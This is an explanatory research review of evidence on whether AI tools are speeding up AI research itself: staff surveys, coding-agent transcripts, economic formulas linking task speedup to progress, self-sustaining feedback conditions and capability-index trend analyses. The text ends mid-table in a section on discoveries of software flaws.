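Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and a company can quickly survey its own staff. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked instead about the value of their work, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times.

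People can give both answers without contradicting themselves, because the time saved includes "Cadillac tasks", such as an interactive dashboard that would take a long time to build by hand but matters little to the project.

Suppose that, with AI, a researcher finishes her usual four weeks of work in two. She spends the other two weeks on extra tools and charts that would have taken ten weeks by hand, and her manager considers them as valuable as six weeks of her usual work. A survey could then get several different answers from her, all of them correct:

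| What the survey asks | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster do you do your old tasks? | 4 weeks ÷ 2 weeks | 2 times |
| How much longer would everything you did this month have taken without AI? | (4 + 10) weeks ÷ 4 weeks | 3.5 times |
| How much more valuable was your month's work? | (4 + 6) weeks ÷ 4 weeks | 2.5 times |
| How much of your time went on work you would not have done without AI? | 2 weeks ÷ 4 weeks | Half |

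The value question comes closest to measuring researcher uplift, which is what matters for AI research, but it is also the hardest to answer, so METR asked it in three ways. It asked respondents how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI.

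Someone who says that a month's work with AI would have taken two months without it should also say that they would have produced half the value without AI. The answers to those two questions differed noticeably, which surprised METR. METR had also expected the question about copies to give higher numbers, because splitting work among several people is inefficient, but it did not clearly do so. The value figures are therefore rough even as a record of what people believe.

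METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. March 2025 fell in the middle of METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its 1.3 figure could still be right, but respondents were recalling a period when the trial's developers had badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

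The respondents also may not be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims that did not fit its sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

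METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or the trial may have made them too cautious. METR slightly favors the first explanation.

As a further check, the survey asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, which is consistent with a large benefit. But METR had to estimate salaries with an AI model, and what an employee would pay is a poor measure of a benefit that goes mostly to the employer.

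Researchers can't reliably correct survey answers for overconfidence using the error found in the first trial. Dividing the median speed answer of 3 by that error of 1.5 would give 2, but the error comes from sixteen people using the tools of early 2025. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. Users may have become better at judging their gains since then, or parallel agents may have made it harder.

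### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has used surveys of its own staff as evidence about how close its models are to speeding up AI research dangerously. It publishes some results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, staff who used the model heavily reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times. A few very large answers probably pulled up the mean.

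According to METR, the surveys for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. With so few people, one or two enthusiasts can change the average a lot, and heavy users can't represent a whole research department. Anthropic later polled 130 people on Slack for its Mythos model, which made the result less dependent on a few individuals but didn't correct errors that most respondents shared.

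One such error may come from the question's wording. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff compare the time they spent on their current tasks with the time those tasks would have taken by hand. In the example above, that would give an answer of 3.5 when the gain in value was 2.5. The staff were also judging their own employer's product. But they had more practice with AI agents than the developers in the 2025 trial, so they may have gained more and may also have judged the gain more accurately.

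METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's size and framing. Larger surveys have not solved the problem. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's later assessment of Anthropic, which found staff reports of dramatic gains "challenging to interpret".

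METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, use large enough samples, and survey managers or people who study productivity. Managers have to decide whether AI tools are worth their cost, so they may be better at judging what the tools contribute. METR has not yet shown that managers' answers are more accurate.

### Using transcripts to set an upper limit

Coding agents record each session, so researchers can estimate the time saved without asking people to remember it. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026 using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each person and day, it divided the time an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by the time the person spent.

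METR had one AI model summarise the long transcripts and another estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The second model ignored failed or abandoned work, and tasks that existed only because of the agent, such as setting it up. METR measured the time actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Each period counted only once, even if the person was running several agents, which avoids the problem with parallel work in the trials. This method may miss time that people spent reading an agent's work without typing.

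Results for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times. The person with the highest figure averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running more agents may explain part of the difference, but the sample is too small to show that, and the extra work may have been less valuable.

METR treats each person's figure as a soft upper bound on how much AI increased their output, because the transcripts cover only work for which people chose to use the agent. In METR's example, someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall.

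People also would not have done some of the work without AI. In an internal Anthropic survey, staff said this was true of 27% of the work they did with Claude. METR asked one of its own staff about eight proposed code changes, and 3.5 of them fell into this category. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. If they had been worthless, the person's gain in value on the eight changes would have been only about half the measured time saving. They presumably had some value, so the true gain lies between half and all of that saving.

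The AI judge also biased the results upward. METR compared its estimates with 34 made by people and found that the judge's were typically within a factor of two or three, but usually too high. It sometimes counted work as successful when the person had given up, and it estimated how long a general software engineer would take, although the staff were specialists who would have worked faster. When METR asked several staff members how much faster the agent had made them, they all gave figures lower than the transcript estimates. Developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated their gains, so these lower figures are a little surprising, and they suggest that the transcript estimates are well above the true uplift.

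The limit is "soft" because AI might help someone even more with work outside the transcripts, such as research in a chat window, though METR thought this unlikely for its own staff. The judge's estimates can be off by a factor of two or three, so the method is too coarse to tell whether a person is 1.5 or 2 times as productive, but it should distinguish no gain from a tenfold or hundredfold one.

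### What each method measures

METR's trial estimate of task speedup in early 2026, 1.04 to 1.22, was probably too low, and the median survey answer of 3 was probably too high. The typical gain may well have been between them, though the two methods covered different people and work. Heavy users in AI companies could have gained more than either group. None of the methods measures progress speedup, which also depends on what limits research once people work faster.

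| Method | What it measures | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | Task speedup from having AI available | No clear direction, but a narrow group of developers and projects |
| Trial, from August 2025 | Task speedup from having AI available | Too low, because people refused to take part, left out tasks and used agents in parallel |
| Fixed-task pilot | Task speedup from a newer model compared with an older one | Leaves out any help the older model gave; may be too high for research with slower feedback |
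| Survey about speed | Perceived task speedup | Too high as a measure of researcher uplift, because people add less valuable work and may overestimate the time saved |
| Survey about value | Perceived researcher uplift | Probably too high, because people seem to overrate AI's help |
| Transcript analysis | Estimated task speedup on work done with an agent | Too high as a measure of researcher uplift, because it leaves out other work and the AI judge overestimates time by hand |

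## How much does faster work speed up progress?

Trials and surveys measure how fast people work, but the pace of AI progress depends on much more than that. To connect the two, researchers first convert task speedup into researcher uplift, which depends on how much of the job AI speeds up and whether people can rearrange the rest. They then convert researcher uplift into progress speedup, which depends on how much the research needs computing power as well as people. Researchers don't have good data for either conversion, so they rely on formulas from economics, which give very different answers.

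### Amdahl's law

The simplest formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Applied to research, it assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before.

Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's job and AI makes it 10 times faster. The coding now takes 4% of the old total instead of 40%, and the other work still takes 60%. The whole job takes 64% of the time it used to, so the researcher uplift is 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56. In general, if AI speeds up a share β of the job by a factor g,

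uplift = 1 ÷ [(1 − β) + β/g]

The overall uplift depends on how much of the work AI doesn't speed up. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 60% of the work would limit the uplift to 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. Making coding 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster raises the uplift by only 6%. An AI system that made the whole job twice as fast would give a larger uplift, of 2.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the limiting form of Amdahl's law, in which automated tasks take almost no time. It assumes AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2.

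### Changing the mix of work

Amdahl's law gives too low an estimate of the speedup if people can change how they work. A researcher who can get code written quickly might try five versions of an idea instead of spending a day arguing about which one is best. She uses more code and less discussion to reach the same result.

Economists describe how easily people can do this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the time needed to write code falls 1% relative to other work, people use σ% more code relative to other work. When σ is 0, they keep the mix of code and other work fixed, as in Amdahl's law. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and people spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and people spend more of their time coding. When σ is exactly 1, the share of their time spent coding stays the same.

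For someone who divides their time as productively as possible, the standard formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) is

uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1 it becomes g^β, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case. If coding is 40% of the job and becomes 10 times faster, the uplift is 1.56 at σ = 0, 1.9 at σ = 0.5, 2.5 at σ = 1 and 4.6 at σ = 2. So even if a trial measured the coding speedup perfectly, researcher uplift would still be uncertain by a factor of about three over this range of σ.

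### Eight times as much code

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) tries to avoid this problem by starting from how much code people produce instead of how fast they produce it. He uses a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, according to which Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

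Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't speed up the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. He also assumes that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. At σ = 1, researcher uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83. Other values of σ change the result surprisingly little:

| σ | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
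|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The amount of code people produce depends on how fast they code and how long they spend on it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less time coding as they get faster, so producing eight times as much code takes an enormous speedup. If it is a good substitute, they code for most of the day, and a speedup of about 5 is enough. The uplift is almost the same in both cases because the larger speedup matters less. These two effects cancel most closely when output rises by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to 8.

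The code figure is also evidence against a completely fixed mix of work. If other work took half of everyone's time and each project still needed the same amount of it, code output could at most double, however fast people coded. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that people code more than 23 times faster but spend less than 17% of their time coding.

The estimate depends much more on what share of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumes half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. At σ = 1, a share of 40% gives an uplift of 2.3, a third gives 2, and a quarter gives 1.7. Kwa also tries a version where AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code, and gets an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7.

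#### Longer code and wasted code

Some of the extra code may be due to wordiness. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task with it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, near the middle of that range, real output is 4.4 times the old level instead of 8. Kwa then gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1 from the version with two kinds of code. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

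Other code may work but serve only "Cadillac tasks" that contribute little to research. The formula allows for some of this, since each extra piece of code adds less value than the last. But it assumes that people stop coding once their time would be better spent on something else. They might continue if coding with AI is fun, or if their employer treats the amount of code as a sign of success. Some of the code also goes into products, which may greatly increase a company's revenue without helping its research much.

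Nate Rush, also at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single measure. He suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about who counts as a contributor.

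Rush's objection is serious, because a count of lines of code doesn't measure whether they were worth writing. Kwa still considers an uplift below 2 unlikely, and his central estimate is about 2.5. The uplift could be higher, partly because he counts only AI's help with code. If AI also makes the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as fast, his figure of 2.83 rises to 3.2.

Counting finished work as well as code would help settle the matter. In a made-up example, if a software company wrote four times as much code with AI but released only 1.4 times as many products, coding would have a weight of about a quarter in the Cobb–Douglas formula, half of what Kwa assumes. Eight times as much code at Anthropic would then mean an uplift of about 1.7.

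### Waiting for chips

Researchers who work faster want to run more experiments, and they have to share the same chips. Kwa borrows a rule from Greenblatt in which the speed of research and development is

(researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5. Kwa compares this with Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate of progress, and uses it to explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that it was well short of a doubling.

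If Greenblatt's rule covers only the search for better methods, the threshold is further away than Kwa suggests. Better methods supply only about half of yearly progress, so that search would have to go three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Under the rule, that takes a researcher uplift of about 7.4.

The exponent for labour is a rough guess, and it depends on what kind of labour AI adds. Kwa's uplift is "serial", meaning that AI is as useful as having everyone work that many times faster. Multiplying the number of staff by the same factor helps less, because people have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. The simpler model that METR published in February measures labour by the number of workers and gives it a weight of 12% to 35%, with compute making up the rest. In that model, tripling the workforce makes research at most about 1.5 times as fast.

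Under either of these rules, enough labour can make research as fast as you like, even with no more chips. That isn't true if labour and compute are complements. With compute fixed and the same weights of 55% and 45%, the general formula is

research speedup = [0.55 × uplift^ρ + 0.45]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula has the same shape as Amdahl's law. Research can then go at most 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, times as fast, even with unlimited labour. If σ is above 1, the speed-up has no limit.

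In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy many more chips per researcher. They fitted two versions of the CES formula. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

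The data are thin, and nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If a method that works on a small model usually works on a large one, researchers can save chips by testing on small models. If it often fails at full size, they need ever larger tests, which extra labour cannot replace. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

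A shortage of chips also eases as companies buy more. Kwa notes that compute is tripling each year, and under Greenblatt's rule that alone multiplies research inputs by about 1.6 a year. If compute grew eightfold in two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5, AI research would go about 5 times as fast as before, with AI's help accounting for only a doubling and the added chips for the rest.

### When feedback sustains itself

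The formulas so far treat AI's help as a fixed amount, but in practice it grows as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They measure algorithms by how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. Their condition depends on three elasticities:

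- **p** is how much the flow of new improvements rises when algorithms are 1% better, apart from any help from better models. Researchers can build on earlier work, but they also use up the easiest ideas.
- **c** is how much models' capabilities rise when algorithms are 1% better.
- **q** is how much the flow of improvements rises when capabilities are 1% higher.

Acceleration sustains itself if

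p + q × c > 1

In words, progress accelerates only if making algorithms 1% better raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1%, with no extra staff or chips. If the flow rises by exactly 1%, algorithms keep improving at the same percentage rate, because the flow has grown only in proportion to their level. If p is 0.4 and q × c is 0.5, the total is 0.9, so each further 1% takes slightly longer than the last. If q × c rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and each further 1% arrives sooner than the last.

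This is a different question from how large the progress speedup is. AI might double the pace of a company's research while the total is still 0.9, and the pace would then fall back unless the company kept adding staff or chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar condition using a "reproduction number", which is above 1 when improvements amplify each other from one development cycle to the next. It shows that this amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without it.

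#### Putting numbers in the condition

Cunningham and colleagues estimate AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In past data, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, and they assume that a tenfold increase in algorithmic efficiency would add the same. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort produces an equal percentage increase in efficiency.

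For feedback to sustain itself, the 15 points that come from a tenfold improvement in algorithms must therefore raise research effort about tenfold, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from a newer model, and a 9% rise per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that research effort includes compute as well as people's work, so it rises less than people's productivity does. If the true gain were twofold,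 the rise per point would be only about 4%.

On the other hand, the 15% requirement could be too high. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms as a whole improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the requirement would drop to about 7%, and their 9% figure would exceed it. But research effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that earlier estimates were too uncertain to show whether the return to research was above or below 1.

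An average since early 2025 also can't show whether the latest models have already passed the requirement. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more now than before. In a July 2026 METR note on the work by Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part.

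Even if the condition holds, it may not hold for long. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can soon run out of the ones within its reach. For example, if software uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, no amount of research can make it more than twice as efficient. Gains may also remain narrow, with AI getting much better at tasks it can easily check, such as making code run faster, while its other abilities improve at the old pace.

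### How the AI Futures Project computes its multiplier

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, has tried to estimate the effect of AI help by asking what a company would do with it. As the first section explained, its multiplier compares weeks of progress in algorithms with and without recent AI. To get from coding that is about 100 times faster to a multiplier of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much faster research would go for each of several reasons:

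- The company could give most of its chips to its most important project for a while, because the next experiment would be ready when the last one finished (1.5 to 3 times).
- Researchers could find ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- AI could catch bugs before a run and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- Each experiment could test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- Copies of one AI system would share the same blind spots, which might slow research down (0.8 to 1 times).

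Multiplying these gives about 5.8, with a range from 3.4 to 10, and they settled on 5. The list is useful because it gives concrete ways for labour to make up for a lack of chips. But multiplying the guesses also multiplies their errors. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the same method to AI that could replace the best researchers, they got 417, which they rejected as too high.

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25 instead, relying mainly on surveys. One calculation starts from a company whose staff all work 30 times faster. Each hour of their work then has only a thirtieth of the chips, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate would cut progress per hour of work to 22% of its usual rate. Research would go 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times as fast. Adjustments for more and better workers and for less diversity bring the result to 26. To get the 22%, they started from informal polls on how much a tenfold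 cut in compute would slow people down, then adjusted the results by judgement because AI companies depend more heavily on compute.

Forecasts also need multipliers for the years before AI reaches such levels. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, guessed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might make algorithmic progress only 15% faster. They meant the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially until coding was fully automated. In their example, a multiplier rising from 1.1 to 8.5 should have been 1.87 at the halfway point, but a mistake in their code made it 3.06. As a result, AI sped up research much earlier in their forecast than they intended.

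The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this path with a chain of formulas and renamed the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". The model first estimates how many coding tasks AI can do, then combines the work of people and AI into coding labour. It combines coding labour with compute to get the number of experiments, and multiplies this by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The resulting research effort improves algorithms, which makes the next models better at coding and research.

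The new model treats labour and compute as mild complements, with a σ of about 0.87. It also corrects the assumption that if AI permanently doubled research output, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would permanently double too. If ideas get harder to find, growth doubles at first and then slows again. These changes made the estimated early effects of AI help much smaller and pushed the group's forecast for full coding automation several years later.

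In 2026 the AI Futures Project began fitting the model to estimates of how much AI currently speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimate was a speedup of 2 times, with 20 times at full automation of coding. He based the current figure on METR's trial, Anthropic's staff survey and a private estimate by Greenblatt, so the weaknesses of those sources also affect the model.

### One task speedup, three results

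The table below again assumes that coding takes up 40% of the job and becomes 10 times faster. It applies Amdahl's law, the Cobb–Douglas formula and a σ of 2 twice each, first to researchers' time and then to labour and compute. It also assumes that labour has a weight of 55% in research and that AI does not change the supply of chips. As in the hypothetical laboratory, better methods supply half of overall progress, so the progress speedup is halfway between 1 and the research speedup.

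None of the results reaches a speedup of 2. In the Cobb–Douglas row, coding would have to become about 150 times faster for progress to double. A company could narrow the range fairly easily by recording how its researchers spend their time, since the three models imply very different shares of time spent on coding.

| Model | Task speedup for coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift | Research speedup with compute fixed | Progress speedup |
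|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law | 10 | 6% | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | 10 | 40% | 2.51 | 1.66 | 1.33 |
| Easy substitution (σ = 2) | 10 | 87% | 4.60 | 2.66 | 1.83 |

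## Do public records show that AI progress has accelerated?

One can measure whether AI models have been improving faster, rather than measuring the researchers who produce them. The result reflects everything that affects progress, so this method requires no assumption about how labour and chips combine. For the same reason, it cannot by itself show how much of a change is due to AI.

### Many tests on one scale

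A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, covers only a short stretch of progress. Weak models get almost everything wrong, and within a few years or even months the best ones get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks on one scale. They assume that every model has a single ability, that every benchmark has a single difficulty, and that

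score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark also has its own slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

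Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easier one, model B scores 50% on the harder one, and a third model scores 88% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one. By the formula, a score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 88% means that its ability is 2 units higher. The third model's scores therefore show that the harder benchmark is 2 units more difficult than the easier one, so B is 2 units more able than A.

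Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses this method to calculate its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so a rate such as 15 points a year is meaningful only when compared with another rate. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

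A single number also hides differences between skills. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by three points.

A more basic objection is that the gaps between scores depend on the index's formula. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as a step from 115 to 130. If the index spreads out recent models more than older ones, steady progress will look like acceleration.

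### Fitting a line with a break

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests whether the index has been rising faster, using only the 17 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 that beat every earlier score. For each of 5,000 possible dates for a change of pace, Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at that date. The sum of the squared distances between the lines and the models' scores was smallest for 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

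Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even if nothing has changed, so Epoch also used measures that penalise extra flexibility. Two lines still fit better by those measures. Epoch also repeated the fit on random resamples of its data, which gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio.

Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two or three months, but when progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which people can then check against other evidence.

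### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a more careful study. It uses four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch chose the models for each measure in four ways, such as keeping only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three large companies. It then fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity on a fixed date.

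Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted scores that had not been used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the early models, compared the predictions with the next six months of results, then added another model to the fit and repeated. This is a harder test than fitting old data closely, because a curve that follows every random variation in past scores usually predicts new ones badly.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, no matter how Epoch chose the models. Two separate lines described the data best, one for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data almost as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact rate.

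WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break in the trend.

The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the break that Epoch's earlier analysis found. That analysis may have put the break too early. Its two lines had to meet, so it could represent a sudden jump only by starting the steeper line sooner.

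Either date is too early for AI to have done much of the research. In METR's trial in early 2025, AI still slowed experienced developers down. Likelier causes are more reinforcement learning, more computing power spent on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. Epoch lists all three, and they arrived within a few months of each other. Researchers had found a better way to train models, and progress sped up without much help from AI.

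By the summer of 2026 AI was probably helping much more with AI research, but the public index shows no second break in the trend. In an update based on data from 1 September, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had improved by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 162.5, when the trend line was at 162.0. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September was also almost exactly on the line.

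The straight line doesn't rule out a recent change in pace. Epoch gives a range in which it expects the next record-setting model's score to fall 90% of the time, and by autumn that range extended more than 5 points above the line. If the pace had doubled to 28 points a year in June, a new model would not have scored above the range until about November. A straight line could also mean that AI's help is only offsetting a slowdown.

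The index is best at detecting progress on tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch's three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November the institute tried six models on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index.

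### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used it to check whether its own models were improving faster. It did not let a computer choose the date of the break, but placed it at each of the three preceding models in turn. Two of the results were:

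| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio | Newer models after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 1 |

Moving the break by one model turns a near doubling into a more than fourfold rise. The growth before the break hardly changes, because it is based on a longer series of models. But only Mythos Preview comes after Opus 4.6, so its score alone determines the slope of the second line. The two models came out about two months apart, so converting the gain to an annual rate multiplies it, and any error in it, by six. If the score for Mythos Preview were 2 points too high, the growth rate would be 12 points a year too high. With the break at Opus 4.5, the second line includes one more model and covers more than twice as much time, so the same error would change the growth rate by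 less than half as much.

The result also depends on the release date assigned to Mythos Preview, which was at first available only to selected partners. Counting it as released a month later reduces the growth after Opus 4.6 by a third.

The score was also unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic recalculated it 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to get a margin of error. The margin reflects how much the score depends on individual benchmarks, but not whether the collection as a whole favours Anthropic's models.

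The distance from the old trend is a steadier measure of the jump. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later in April, was only about 1 point above the same line, within the margin of error.

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four explanations for the jump. First, it could be chance or Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Second, Anthropic could have used far more training compute than usual, which would fit with Mythos Preview costing about five times as much to use. Third, the model could have learned general skills that help with long tasks of every kind. Fourth, AI could have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast. In spring 2026, Todd found the first two most plausible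 but thought it was too early to tell.

Public scores give some support to the idea that Anthropic was catching up. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below the trend for record-setting models when it came out. Outsiders who converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's scale put it close to that trend. Anthropic could therefore have sped up relative to its own past while the field as a whole kept its pace.

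Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the gains, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but did not publish it. It also pointed out that Mythos Preview could not have sped up its own development, so any AI help must have come from earlier models.

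Another of Anthropic's arguments is weaker because it depends on a low estimate of how much extra labour contributes to progress. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Under Greenblatt's rule from the previous section, an uplift of 3.5 to 7.4 times would be enough, depending on whether the rule covers all progress or only the search for better methods.

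### Software flaws, proofs and algorithms

Benchmarks measure what models can do under test conditions. If AI is speeding up research in practice, the rate of discoveries should rise. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a rise from January 2026 in security, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

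The clearest rise was in security vulnerabilities, flaws in software that attackers could exploit:

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, up to | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
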